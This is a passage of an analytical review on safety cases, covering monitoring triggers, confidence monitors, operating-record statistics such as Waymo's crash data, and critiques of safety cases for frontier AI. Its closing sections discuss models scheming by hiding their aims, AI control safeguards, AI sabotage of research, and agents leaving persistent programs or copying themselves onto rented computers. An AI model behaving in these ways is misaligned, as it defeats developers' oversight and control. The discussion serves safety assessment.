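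The trigger for missed pedestrians is meant as an early warning. In the example, the detector comfortably exceeded its requirement in tests, so a miss rate 10% higher would still be acceptable. The team counts misses over 1,000 miles of operation and compares the result with the trigger.

Suppose the detector missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in tests, so that the trigger is 2.2. Misses come in whole numbers, so 3 in one window are enough to exceed it. If the misses are independent and the true rate is still 2, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 3 or more is

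1 − *e*⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2) ≈ 0.32

The trigger would therefore go off in about a third of windows even when nothing was wrong. If the rate had risen by 10%, the trigger would go off in about 38% of windows, so an alarm would provide almost no evidence of such a rise.

A longer window helps, because chance variation grows more slowly than the count. If the team expects *m* misses, the count typically varies by about √*m*. To hold false alarms to 5%, the 10% margin has to be about 1.645 times as large as that variation:

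0.1 × *m* = 1.645 × √*m*, which gives *m* ≈ 270

At 2 misses per 1,000 miles, the team needs about 135,000 miles. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers this in two weeks, but a trial with ten cars needs four and a half months. Even then, the team would miss a 10% rise about half the time, because the expected count would be right at the trigger. To catch such a rise 95% of the time, with false alarms still at 5%, it would need about 570,000 miles and a trigger about 5% above the test rate. To detect a doubling of the miss rate with the same two error rates, it would need only about 9,000 miles and a suitable trigger.

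A trigger therefore needs a window as well as a percentage. The percentage should also depend on the margin between the test rate and the safety requirement. If the requirement allowed 3 misses per 1,000 miles, the team could set the trigger at 2.5, which is 25% above the test rate, and would need only about 22,000 miles. It could also combine a short window to catch large changes with a long one to catch small changes. But false alarms add up across windows and triggers. With consecutive two-week windows, a 5% false alarm rate per window means more than one false alarm a year on average from this trigger alone. The real figure would probably be higher, because misses tend to cluster on foggy mornings and the test rate is an estimate.

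Monitoring an assumption is often quicker than waiting for its consequences. In the earlier pedestrian-detector example, the safety case failed because 30% of driving was at night instead of the assumed 10%. A light sensor can measure that share using data from every mile, without anyone needing to know whether the detector missed a pedestrian.

### Confidence that the assumptions hold

*CUBICS* (2026) criticises run-time monitors because they typically report only whether a system has violated a constraint, without indicating how confident anyone should be about the probability of failure. It may even be uncertain whether the weather counts as rain. Monitoring also tends to make little use of what engineers proved before release, according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025).

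Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, try to address both problems. They start from a mathematical proof that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and estimate during operation how likely it is that they do. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof depends on six assumptions:

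- The vehicle is in a state for which the proof succeeded.
- It responds to commands as the model predicts.
- It measures its distance and heading relative to the pipeline accurately enough.
- It measures the distance to an obstacle accurately enough.
- It doesn't miss any obstacles.
- It doesn't report obstacles that aren't there.

A strong current could break the second assumption, and murky water any of the last four.

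The first three always matter. Missed obstacles matter only while the vehicle reports no obstacle, and false or badly measured ones matter only while it reports one. (The formula in the paper swaps missed and false obstacles, but the explanation beside it is clear.) Leaving out whatever is irrelevant at the moment prevents needless alarms. The vehicle cannot observe its true distance from an obstacle, so each monitor produces a probability that its assumption holds. The combined probability should be a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe, because a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident.

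Combining the probabilities is difficult because the assumptions may not be independent. If five relevant assumptions each have a 95% probability of holding and are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 77%. But one murky image can break several assumptions at once, and if all five always failed together, the chance would be 95%.

The same group tested simple versions in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). They simulated a car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that sometimes has a stuck fin, with two assumptions for each. The assumptions were closely related to safety: when either failed, the car was safe only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%. Multiplying the two monitors' probabilities gave a combined confidence that was useful as a warning. Given one safe case and one unsafe case, it was higher for the safe one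 about 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures were better than those of either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle.

The probabilities were less trustworthy. In the worst confidence range, they were about 18 percentage points too optimistic for both systems. A more cautious calibration removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error from 11 points to 31, and it hardly helped the car. Such a monitor can signal when a vehicle should slow down or ask for help, but its output is not yet accurate enough to use as a probability in a safety case.

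According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the rules for how much new readings should change confidence in a claim are an open research problem. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes one such rule. Its example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. In a simulator, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

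Suppose two frames out of ten are violations. If the developers added the ten frames to the test results, their estimate of the detector's reliability would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the test record is much larger. Herd and Heinemann's rule instead reduces confidence at once when there are violations and raises it slowly while there are none. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators act only when a drop lasts for a minimum number of observations, so that they don't overreact.

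The drawback is that the result no longer follows from the ordinary rules of probability, as Herd and Heinemann acknowledge, so it is harder to say what a given level of confidence means. They also expect that the thresholds may need extensive tuning. The position of every cone is known in the simulator, whereas a car on the road must rely on its own sensors.

### Revising the argument

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team could maintain the safety argument for an automated vehicle. The team starts with a general template, adapts it to the particular vehicle during development, and keeps revising the argument after deployment. The paper's example is a fleet of automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs on motorways. The operational design domain excludes heavy snow, so a truck has to recognise when heavy snow begins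 and bring itself into a safe condition. One indicator is how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall.

If this rate crosses its threshold, the team looks for the cause. Sometimes the team only needs to recalibrate the threshold or the assumption behind it. If the trucks are bad at recognising snow, they may need different sensors or a narrower domain, and the structure of the argument has to change too. A revision can also expose a fault in the template. The template in the example includes claims that the truck measures the conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its domain, but no claim that it then carries out the safe manoeuvre. A team that adds the missing claim for one truck should also correct the template for future projects.

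Loba and colleagues expect that various violations in early commercial operation may require only recalibration. That is reasonable if the first thresholds were guesses, but raising a threshold is also the easiest way to stop an alarm. A new threshold needs at least as good a justification as the old one, and that justification should come from the safety requirement, not from the readings that exceeded the old threshold.

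They also insist that a deployed vehicle should never be without a valid argument. Under UL 4600, a violated indicator means that a claim is already false, so the two positions are compatible only if the first claim to fail is stricter than safety requires. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's 10% trigger has this kind of margin, since the detector still meets its requirement when an alarm goes off.

For AI systems that change often, Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe" after each update. Its evidence includes a formal procedure for changes, indicators that stay within limits set in advance, and no statistically significant decline from the previous version. The last condition is easy to meet with a small test. If a team expects 2 misses in 1,000 miles and the new version has 5, the increase is not significant at the usual 5% level. The team should have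 to show that any decline is smaller than a stated amount, which takes far more data.

### Too much evidence and no shared tools

Lee and colleagues themselves doubt that dynamic safety cases can work at scale. They warn that live data could continuously produce more evidence than developers can handle, and that it is difficult to update an argument automatically when an AI system's behaviour changes. They also see no unified standards or robust infrastructure for automating the work. For the most capable models, developers would need such standards and infrastructure, as well as agreement on which sources of live data to trust.

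The best response to the overload is to monitor fewer components. Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, accept that nobody can monitor every component of a complicated machine. They start from a fault tree, which shows how combinations of component failures lead to a hazard, and rank the components by how much the risk would grow if each one failed. Engineers review the ranking and choose what to monitor. For each chosen component, they calculate the highest failure rate that would still let the whole system meet its safety target. Each limit is linked to the part of the safety argument that engineers should revisit if the failure rate exceeds it.

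In their example, the probability that component failure disables an automated factory vehicle's obstacle detection must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the calculated figure is 7.36 × 10⁻⁸. The control system's failure rate could rise more than eightfold, from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 3.41 × 10⁻¹², before anyone had to act. This trigger is much better justified than a round 10%, but no fleet could measure such a rise. Even at the higher rate, 10,000 vehicles running day and night would have one failure in more than 3,000 years, so in practice the trigger is a single failure. The calculation also assumes that failure rates are constant and independent, which doesn't hold for a learned detector because its failure rates change with the mix of inputs.

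Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, present a prototype tool that stores safety cases in an international standard format. The tool links the argument to the engineering files behind it, identifies which parts of the argument a changed file affects, and can re-evaluate the safety case with data from operation. They demonstrate it on an underwater vehicle. A shared format exists, but it and the prototype are still far from the common infrastructure that Lee and colleagues have in mind.

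Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the monitoring process as well. One of their additional indicators detects losses that no lower-level indicator warned of. Another detects violations that continue after the team has supposedly dealt with them. A third, which applies directly to the overload, detects new violations of an indicator that arrive before the team has finished analysing the earlier ones. Ratiu and colleagues call for immediate emergency measures when this happens, because the team is no longer keeping up. They have not yet validated these indicators in practice.

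Monitoring assumptions and revising the case are easier for a machine with known parts. Jaradat and Punnekkat can decide what to leave out because a fault tree connects each component to a hazard. Nobody has a comparable diagram for a general-purpose model, so its developer would have to work out which of millions of conversations bear on which claim before deciding which to ignore.

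## The view that the operating record should carry the argument

An operator can count a system's failures and compare them with the amount of use, even when nobody can trace a failure to a component. Some engineers want this operating record to be the main evidence in a safety case. They argue that if a fleet has driven far enough with few enough crashes, it matters much less whether anyone can explain why its pedestrian detector works.

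Their main reason is that reasoning about a design can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments before operation that turned out badly. Operation also tests assumptions that nobody wrote down. If a safety case for self-driving cars omits horses, the cars will still meet horses on the road, and any collisions will appear in the operating record.

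Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that standards for industrial electronics and railway signalling already allow engineers to argue that a system is "proven in use". They expect learned systems to depend even more on evidence from operation, because machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance.

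A count of failures means little without knowing how much the system was used. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis tripled in Los Angeles as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the record must be long enough that a system no better than *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

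(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000, a system needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A warehouse robot might complete that many in a few weeks.

Road deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as the average driver. By the report's estimate, which Strigini (2021) repeats, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, a company would need about 5 billion miles to show that a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate is safer.

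Aviation regulators have an even stricter target, a probability of catastrophic failure of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the same bound requires 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years to accumulate them. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing could not demonstrate such "ultra-high" reliability for software before it entered service. A system could be much worse than required and still pass every test that is practical to run.

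*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that industries have responded differently. Western aviation regulators check that the developers followed good practice, but don't ask for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing, but it usually applies this to individual protection systems with less extreme targets.

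### Conservative Bayesian inference

The failure-free bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the first trial. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. But nobody can justify a complete distribution. An engineer might be able to defend "I am 80% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000", but not the exact shape of the distribution above and below that value. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that shape.

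*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to establish conservative Bayesian inference. This method uses only the part of a prior belief that the engineer can defend. Its result is the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with that part would give.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, the target the developers were aiming for. The assessor wants to know whether it is at most *p*, a looser limit. After *n* trials without a failure, the worst prior contains only two possibilities. With probability θ, the system fails at a rate of exactly ε, the highest the belief allows for a good system. Otherwise it fails at a rate just above *p*, which makes it unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from a good system. Bayes' theorem then gives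 the worst-case confidence:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.001, the confidence rises from 0.80 to about 0.91 after 1,000 trials and 0.98 after 3,000. It reaches 0.95 after about 1,730, compared with 3,000 for the simple bound. (The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning. The simple bound describes how often the test would catch a bad system, while the Bayesian figure is a probability that this system is good enough.)

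This is the failure-free case of a theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove. Like the theorem, it requires a constant failure probability, independent trials, and a *p* larger than ε. If an assessor asks for a limit tighter than the developers' target, the worst-case confidence is zero, however long the record is.

For road deaths, Zhao and colleagues suppose that the developers aimed to make the car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 10% confident beforehand needs 476 million. If the initial confidence is just under 50%, the formula gives the same 275 million miles as the simple bound.

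To cut the required driving from 275 million miles to 69 million, a company must therefore use other parts of the safety case to justify 90% confidence in an extraordinary claim before its cars have driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by traditional methods. That is an argument about design, which the operating record was supposed to make less important. In the safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, the argument for a learned sensor explicitly includes both kinds of evidence, with one branch for trials and another for how developers built and checked it.

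A single death greatly increases the mileage required. With the same 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a death to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the requirement rises to 3.9 billion miles, about twenty times as far. A company that blames its first fatal crash on bad luck may be right, but it would have to drive that far to show it. The increase is so large because the prior belief allows a good car to be almost perfect, down to an assumed floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be very unlikely for such a car, so it counts heavily against the car being good.

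### Staged deployment

This leaves open how a company can begin, since it needs permission to drive before it has a record. Bishop and colleagues (2022) propose a less demanding requirement. The company estimates its chance of getting through a limited period, such as the next year, without an accident, instead of proving a very low accident rate. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future use that keeps the risk within an accepted limit, and each period of safe use extends it.

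A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car's self-driving functions will never cause a mishap, and knows nothing about how bad the car is otherwise. Before any driving, the worst-case chance of completing a long period safely is only 90%. After *n* miles without a mishap, the chance of another *n* is

[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)²ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

where *q* is the mishap rate of a bad car. Very bad cars would have failed already, and nearly perfect ones would probably survive the next stage too. The most dangerous value lies between them. For a record of 100,000 miles, it is about one mishap every 140,000 miles, and the chance of a second safe 100,000 miles is then about 97%. Once the company has driven 200,000 miles, the same 97% applies to the next 200,000.

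The horizon is measured in miles, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day cover 100,000 miles in ten days. If the company doubles the fleet for the next stage, that stage also lasts ten days, although the record is twice as long. Bishop and colleagues therefore treat fleet growth as something to control, so that a manager or regulator can slow production when the horizon gets too close.

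The method suits a heavy truck doing a limited task in a protected open-face mine better than a car for millions of ordinary customers on unpredictable public roads. For both, the first stage depends entirely on the prior confidence. If that confidence is misplaced, other people on the road are at risk until the company finds out.

Waymo (2020) described three stages for expanding to each new location or condition: people drive the cars first, then the software drives with a trained operator on board, and finally the car drives alone. By September 2020 its cars had covered over 20 million miles under software control, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. Waymo decided when to move to the next stage more by judgement than by formula, combining results from many kinds of test with "careful safety and engineering judgment".

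### Waymo's record

The driverless record has since grown more than three-thousandfold. Waymo (2026) reported over 220 million miles through March 2026, and Waymo's latest figures show 271.3 million through June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crash rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

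| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even if bad luck had made it nine, the reduction would still be about 84%.

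The Waymo crash data come from reports that the company must file with the US road safety regulator, and the human data come from police records. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably understates its cars' advantage.

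Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reported when the record had reached 170 million miles. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for when its cars drive. The human average used for comparison also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. As evidence on newer cars, it cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

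Empty taxis also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. There is often nobody inside who could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo answers that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

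An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than average drivers would have on the same streets. They don't settle the question about deaths. Waymo's total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The company also doesn't base its safety argument on this record. It uses a safety case to decide whether a software release is "safe enough" before deployment, and uses the crash statistics afterwards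 to check that process.

### The record's own assumptions

An operating record removes the need for many assumptions about a detector's training data, but relying on it means assuming that the system stayed the same, the mix of conditions will stay the same, the trials were independent, and the reports are complete.

Waymo pools the miles driven by many versions of its software and hardware because dividing them would leave too few per version for statistical analysis. The pooled figure fairly describes what the fleet has done, but the next passenger will ride with the current version, which may have driven only a small part of those miles. The same problem affects any forecast based on a falling failure rate. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a system can improve on average while one update makes it worse, and this will not show in the trend until the next failure. *Reusing Operational Evidence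 After Context Changes* (2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a system that moves to new conditions, but this requires a further prior belief about how the old and new conditions compare.

The second assumption concerns the mix of conditions, which engineers call the operational profile. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) insist that an assessment of a learned component should state this profile explicitly. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about motorways in a blizzard.

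It is hard to check whether operating experience provides independent tests. A hundred cars that drive through the same dry month don't provide a hundred independent tests of wet roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how some doubt about independence affects an assessor's worst-case confidence. At first, confidence rises with each success, as usual. But as the perfect record grows, confidence eventually starts to fall, and in the long run it approaches zero. This happens because a bad system can also have a very long run of successes if easy conditions persist, so a perfect record may come to suggest luck more than safety. The usual formula remains a good approximation for longer when the assessor is nearly certain of independence.

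*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that some failures in the record can even help in this situation, by allowing confidence to grow to certainty. Presumably this is because occasional failures show that the system has not been operating only in easy conditions.

The last assumption is that reporting is complete, which requires more than counting every crash. Waymo relies on police reports for its most serious category and marks a case as "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive in time. The category has only about three cases, so a few missing reports could double the rate, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

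Records of less serious events are harder to interpret. Companies that test self-driving cars with a human supervisor must report disengagements, when the human takes over. Zhao and colleagues advise against using disengagements as a measure of safety, even though they are much more common than crashes. A nervous supervisor may take over for no good reason, and a dangerous moment may pass unnoticed because nothing happened. As the software improves, supervisors may also trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall partly because people are missing problems.

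Even an accurate count of failures may leave out an important detail, the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. They compare assessors who know the type of each failure with assessors who don't. All start 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in ten billion decisions.

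The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but then it can matter a great deal. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed once can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further successes. A better-informed assessor might know that the failure was a false alarm, but have no evidence about how rare false alarms can be in a good monitor. She can't rule out that good monitors never raise one. In that worst case, the false alarm shows that the monitor is not a good one, so her confidence falls to zero and no number of later successes restores it.

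If she can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, recovery is possible but slow. After about 900 billion successful decisions and one failure, she needs roughly 10 trillion more successes, about a thousand times as many as the assessor with the vaguer log needs. The vaguer log therefore supports a far more optimistic claim, even though both assessors use a method designed to be conservative. The method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor puts into it.

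To handle missing types, Salako and Muhammad propose working out the confidence for every possible combination of false alarms and missed dangers and reporting the lowest. This doesn't help if the log is wrong about whether a failure happened. When a monitor brakes and the car stops safely, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator, so the count of false alarms is only as accurate as that reconstruction.

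## The view that these assumptions cannot yet support a safety case

Settling assumptions early, monitoring them and counting failures can all make a safety case more convincing. Some critics doubt that developers should rely on safety cases at all, especially for the most capable AI models. They have separate reasons, so answering one objection may not answer the others. The oldest objection comes from engineering, and it is that people's judgement can suffer when their job is to argue that something is safe.

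### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to arguing toward that conclusion. Summarizing the paper in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, she writes that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect and that reviewers have the same bias as authors.

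Assumptions are particularly prone to confirmation bias because nothing in a safety case diagram prompts anyone to challenge them. For example, the pedestrian detector's safety case assumes that at most 10% of driving happens at night. A team that hopes to keep this assumption might survey customers, find that most of them commute by day, and move on. If the team were trying to disprove it, they would ask who drives at night and soon think of taxi firms.

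The standard example of the problem is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how contractors produced a large amount of paperwork arguing that the aircraft was safe, but missed obvious risks. It lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults. Haddon-Cave's official review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

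Leveson prefers that regulators prescribe what developers must do, based on past accidents. In her reply in the same thread, she argues that people who must follow a set process don't choose what to tell the regulator, so they can't leave out negative evidence.

Her argument favours hazard-led design, in which engineers start from possible harms and work back to the design. In Leveson's own method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers consider each action that controls the system and ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, or mistime it. For the SMIRK braking system, they would ask when it is dangerous not to brake. One obvious answer is when a horse is in the road, which would lead them to require an animal detector in every car instead of assuming that one is there. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, propose using such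 methods for agents built on language models.

A prescribed process makes selective reporting harder, but someone still decides which harms to analyse and how thoroughly. Rules based on past accidents also need a history of similar accidents, and general-purpose models are changing too quickly to have much of one.

Wilkinson (2011), who helped to develop the British safety case regime for offshore oil, similarly argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that oil platforms differ too much for prescription to work as it does for American nuclear submarines, whose fleet is fairly uniform. He accepts the danger of confirmation bias and says that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases rigorously for this reason. He also finds no support for Leveson's statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

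Neither side has much evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found that the British rules had improved how companies identify hazards. But that review dealt with perceived benefits, and major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases prevent them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject the claim that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible concern. Wilkinson's remedy requires a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the assumptions, and Leveson's other main objection is that regulators can't be expected to have it.

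### The first proposals for frontier AI

Despite this dispute, researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers divide a deployment into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developers first argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting. They can argue that the AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it wouldn't try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

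In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what a safety case might contain. They treat risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No operating record could support that limit, since it would require 30 million years of use without such an event. The sketch relies instead on an inability argument, that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

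The sketch also makes its main assumption temporary. It allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the tools around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either limit, the developer must write a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues present this as an illustration, and they say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities. They still recommend that developers start writing safety cases, because an explicit argument makes it easier to find gaps in a risk assessment. Under this format, a system also counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. This defence is reasonable if researchers finish the missing work before the dangerous models are built, and if developers wait for that work.

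### Too little time, and no reason to stop

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will make safety cases arguing that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over a company's lifetime. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he estimates that if companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, the chance that they produce such a case for it is under 20%.

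One obstacle is theft. A company would have to protect its model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this in time. Another is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Even if all the evidence about scheming were favourable, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To reach 0.25%, the safety case needs a further argument that cuts the risk about twelvefold.

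That argument might come from AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is scheming. Greenblatt estimates perhaps a 40% chance that control can't reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. A tenfold reduction would bring the risk to 0.3%, just above his limit. If control's success were independent of the favourable evidence, a company would have only about a 9% chance of getting both.

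These are one researcher's guesses, and the conclusion depends on the limit chosen. At a limit of 1%, which Greenblatt has some sympathy for, control would only have to reduce the risk threefold. At 5%, the favourable evidence on scheming would be enough by itself, although he thinks the company would still need the same protection against theft.

His argument holds even if the models are harmless. An expert who thinks there is an 80% chance that scheming won't be a problem couldn't necessarily demonstrate safety in 80% of cases. A harmless model and a skilled schemer may give the same answers in every test, so even the developer of the harmless model can't make a safety case.

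Earlier AI systems could speed up the missing research. Using optimistic figures, Greenblatt estimates that they might add six years' worth of work before the expert-level system arrives. But five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, and the company would first need good reason to believe that those systems weren't sabotaging the results.

Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without a good safety case, because a pause of several years would end their chances of competing. He wouldn't necessarily want them to pause, because a more responsible company that kept going could use its AI to reduce the risk from less careful rivals. This reasoning is convenient for any company that considers itself the responsible one, and he expects most companies to see themselves that way.

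If failing to make a safety case has no consequences, writing one may do harm. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case leads researchers to argue for safety, under pressure to make the company look good. Leveson raises a similar objection, but Greenblatt proposes a different remedy. He wants companies to publish risk reports that give the evidence for and against risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and places where the evidence can't rule out a danger. Outside experts without a conflict of interest would review each report and whatever the company removed before publication. The reports need not state a level of risk. Anthropic has since published reports of this kind, the first of which was 104 pages long, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

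Letting companies report their evidence instead of arguing for safety could relieve them of the burden of proof. A company that must argue for safety and can't has a reason to stop, but one that only reports its evidence can say that nobody has proved any danger, and it controls where to look. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, and wants them to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety. But he expects a requirement for safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that criticism of a bad safety case would be enough to stop a company. The report he proposes could include a safety case alongside criticism of it.

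Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by the researchers who write them. Writing them made him consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, yet it would misbehave about 100 times in a million conversations. Researchers can get this benefit from a private draft, and it gives no reason to trust the finished document as grounds for release.

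### Where the system ends

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student working among York's safety researchers, argues that even unlimited time and honest companies would not be enough to support a safety case for advanced AI. He says developers who apply safety engineering to these systems immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these with the problems of agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals.

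Assurance starts with drawing a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. If engineers draw it too small, Long explains, they leave out risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too large, they have to address risks they can't control. Engineers then state the operating conditions, and they usually consider only harm from intended use, not from deliberate attacks.

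These steps are difficult but manageable for a car. They are harder for an AI agent with internet access, which can write a program that keeps running after its task ends, leave instructions for a later session, or start copies of itself on rented computers. If the boundary contains only the model, nobody's safety case covers the program, but if it contains everything the agent might build, the developer has promised to control things that don't exist yet. Clymer and colleagues' division into subsystems has the same difficulty, because an agent can add subsystems after the analysis is complete.

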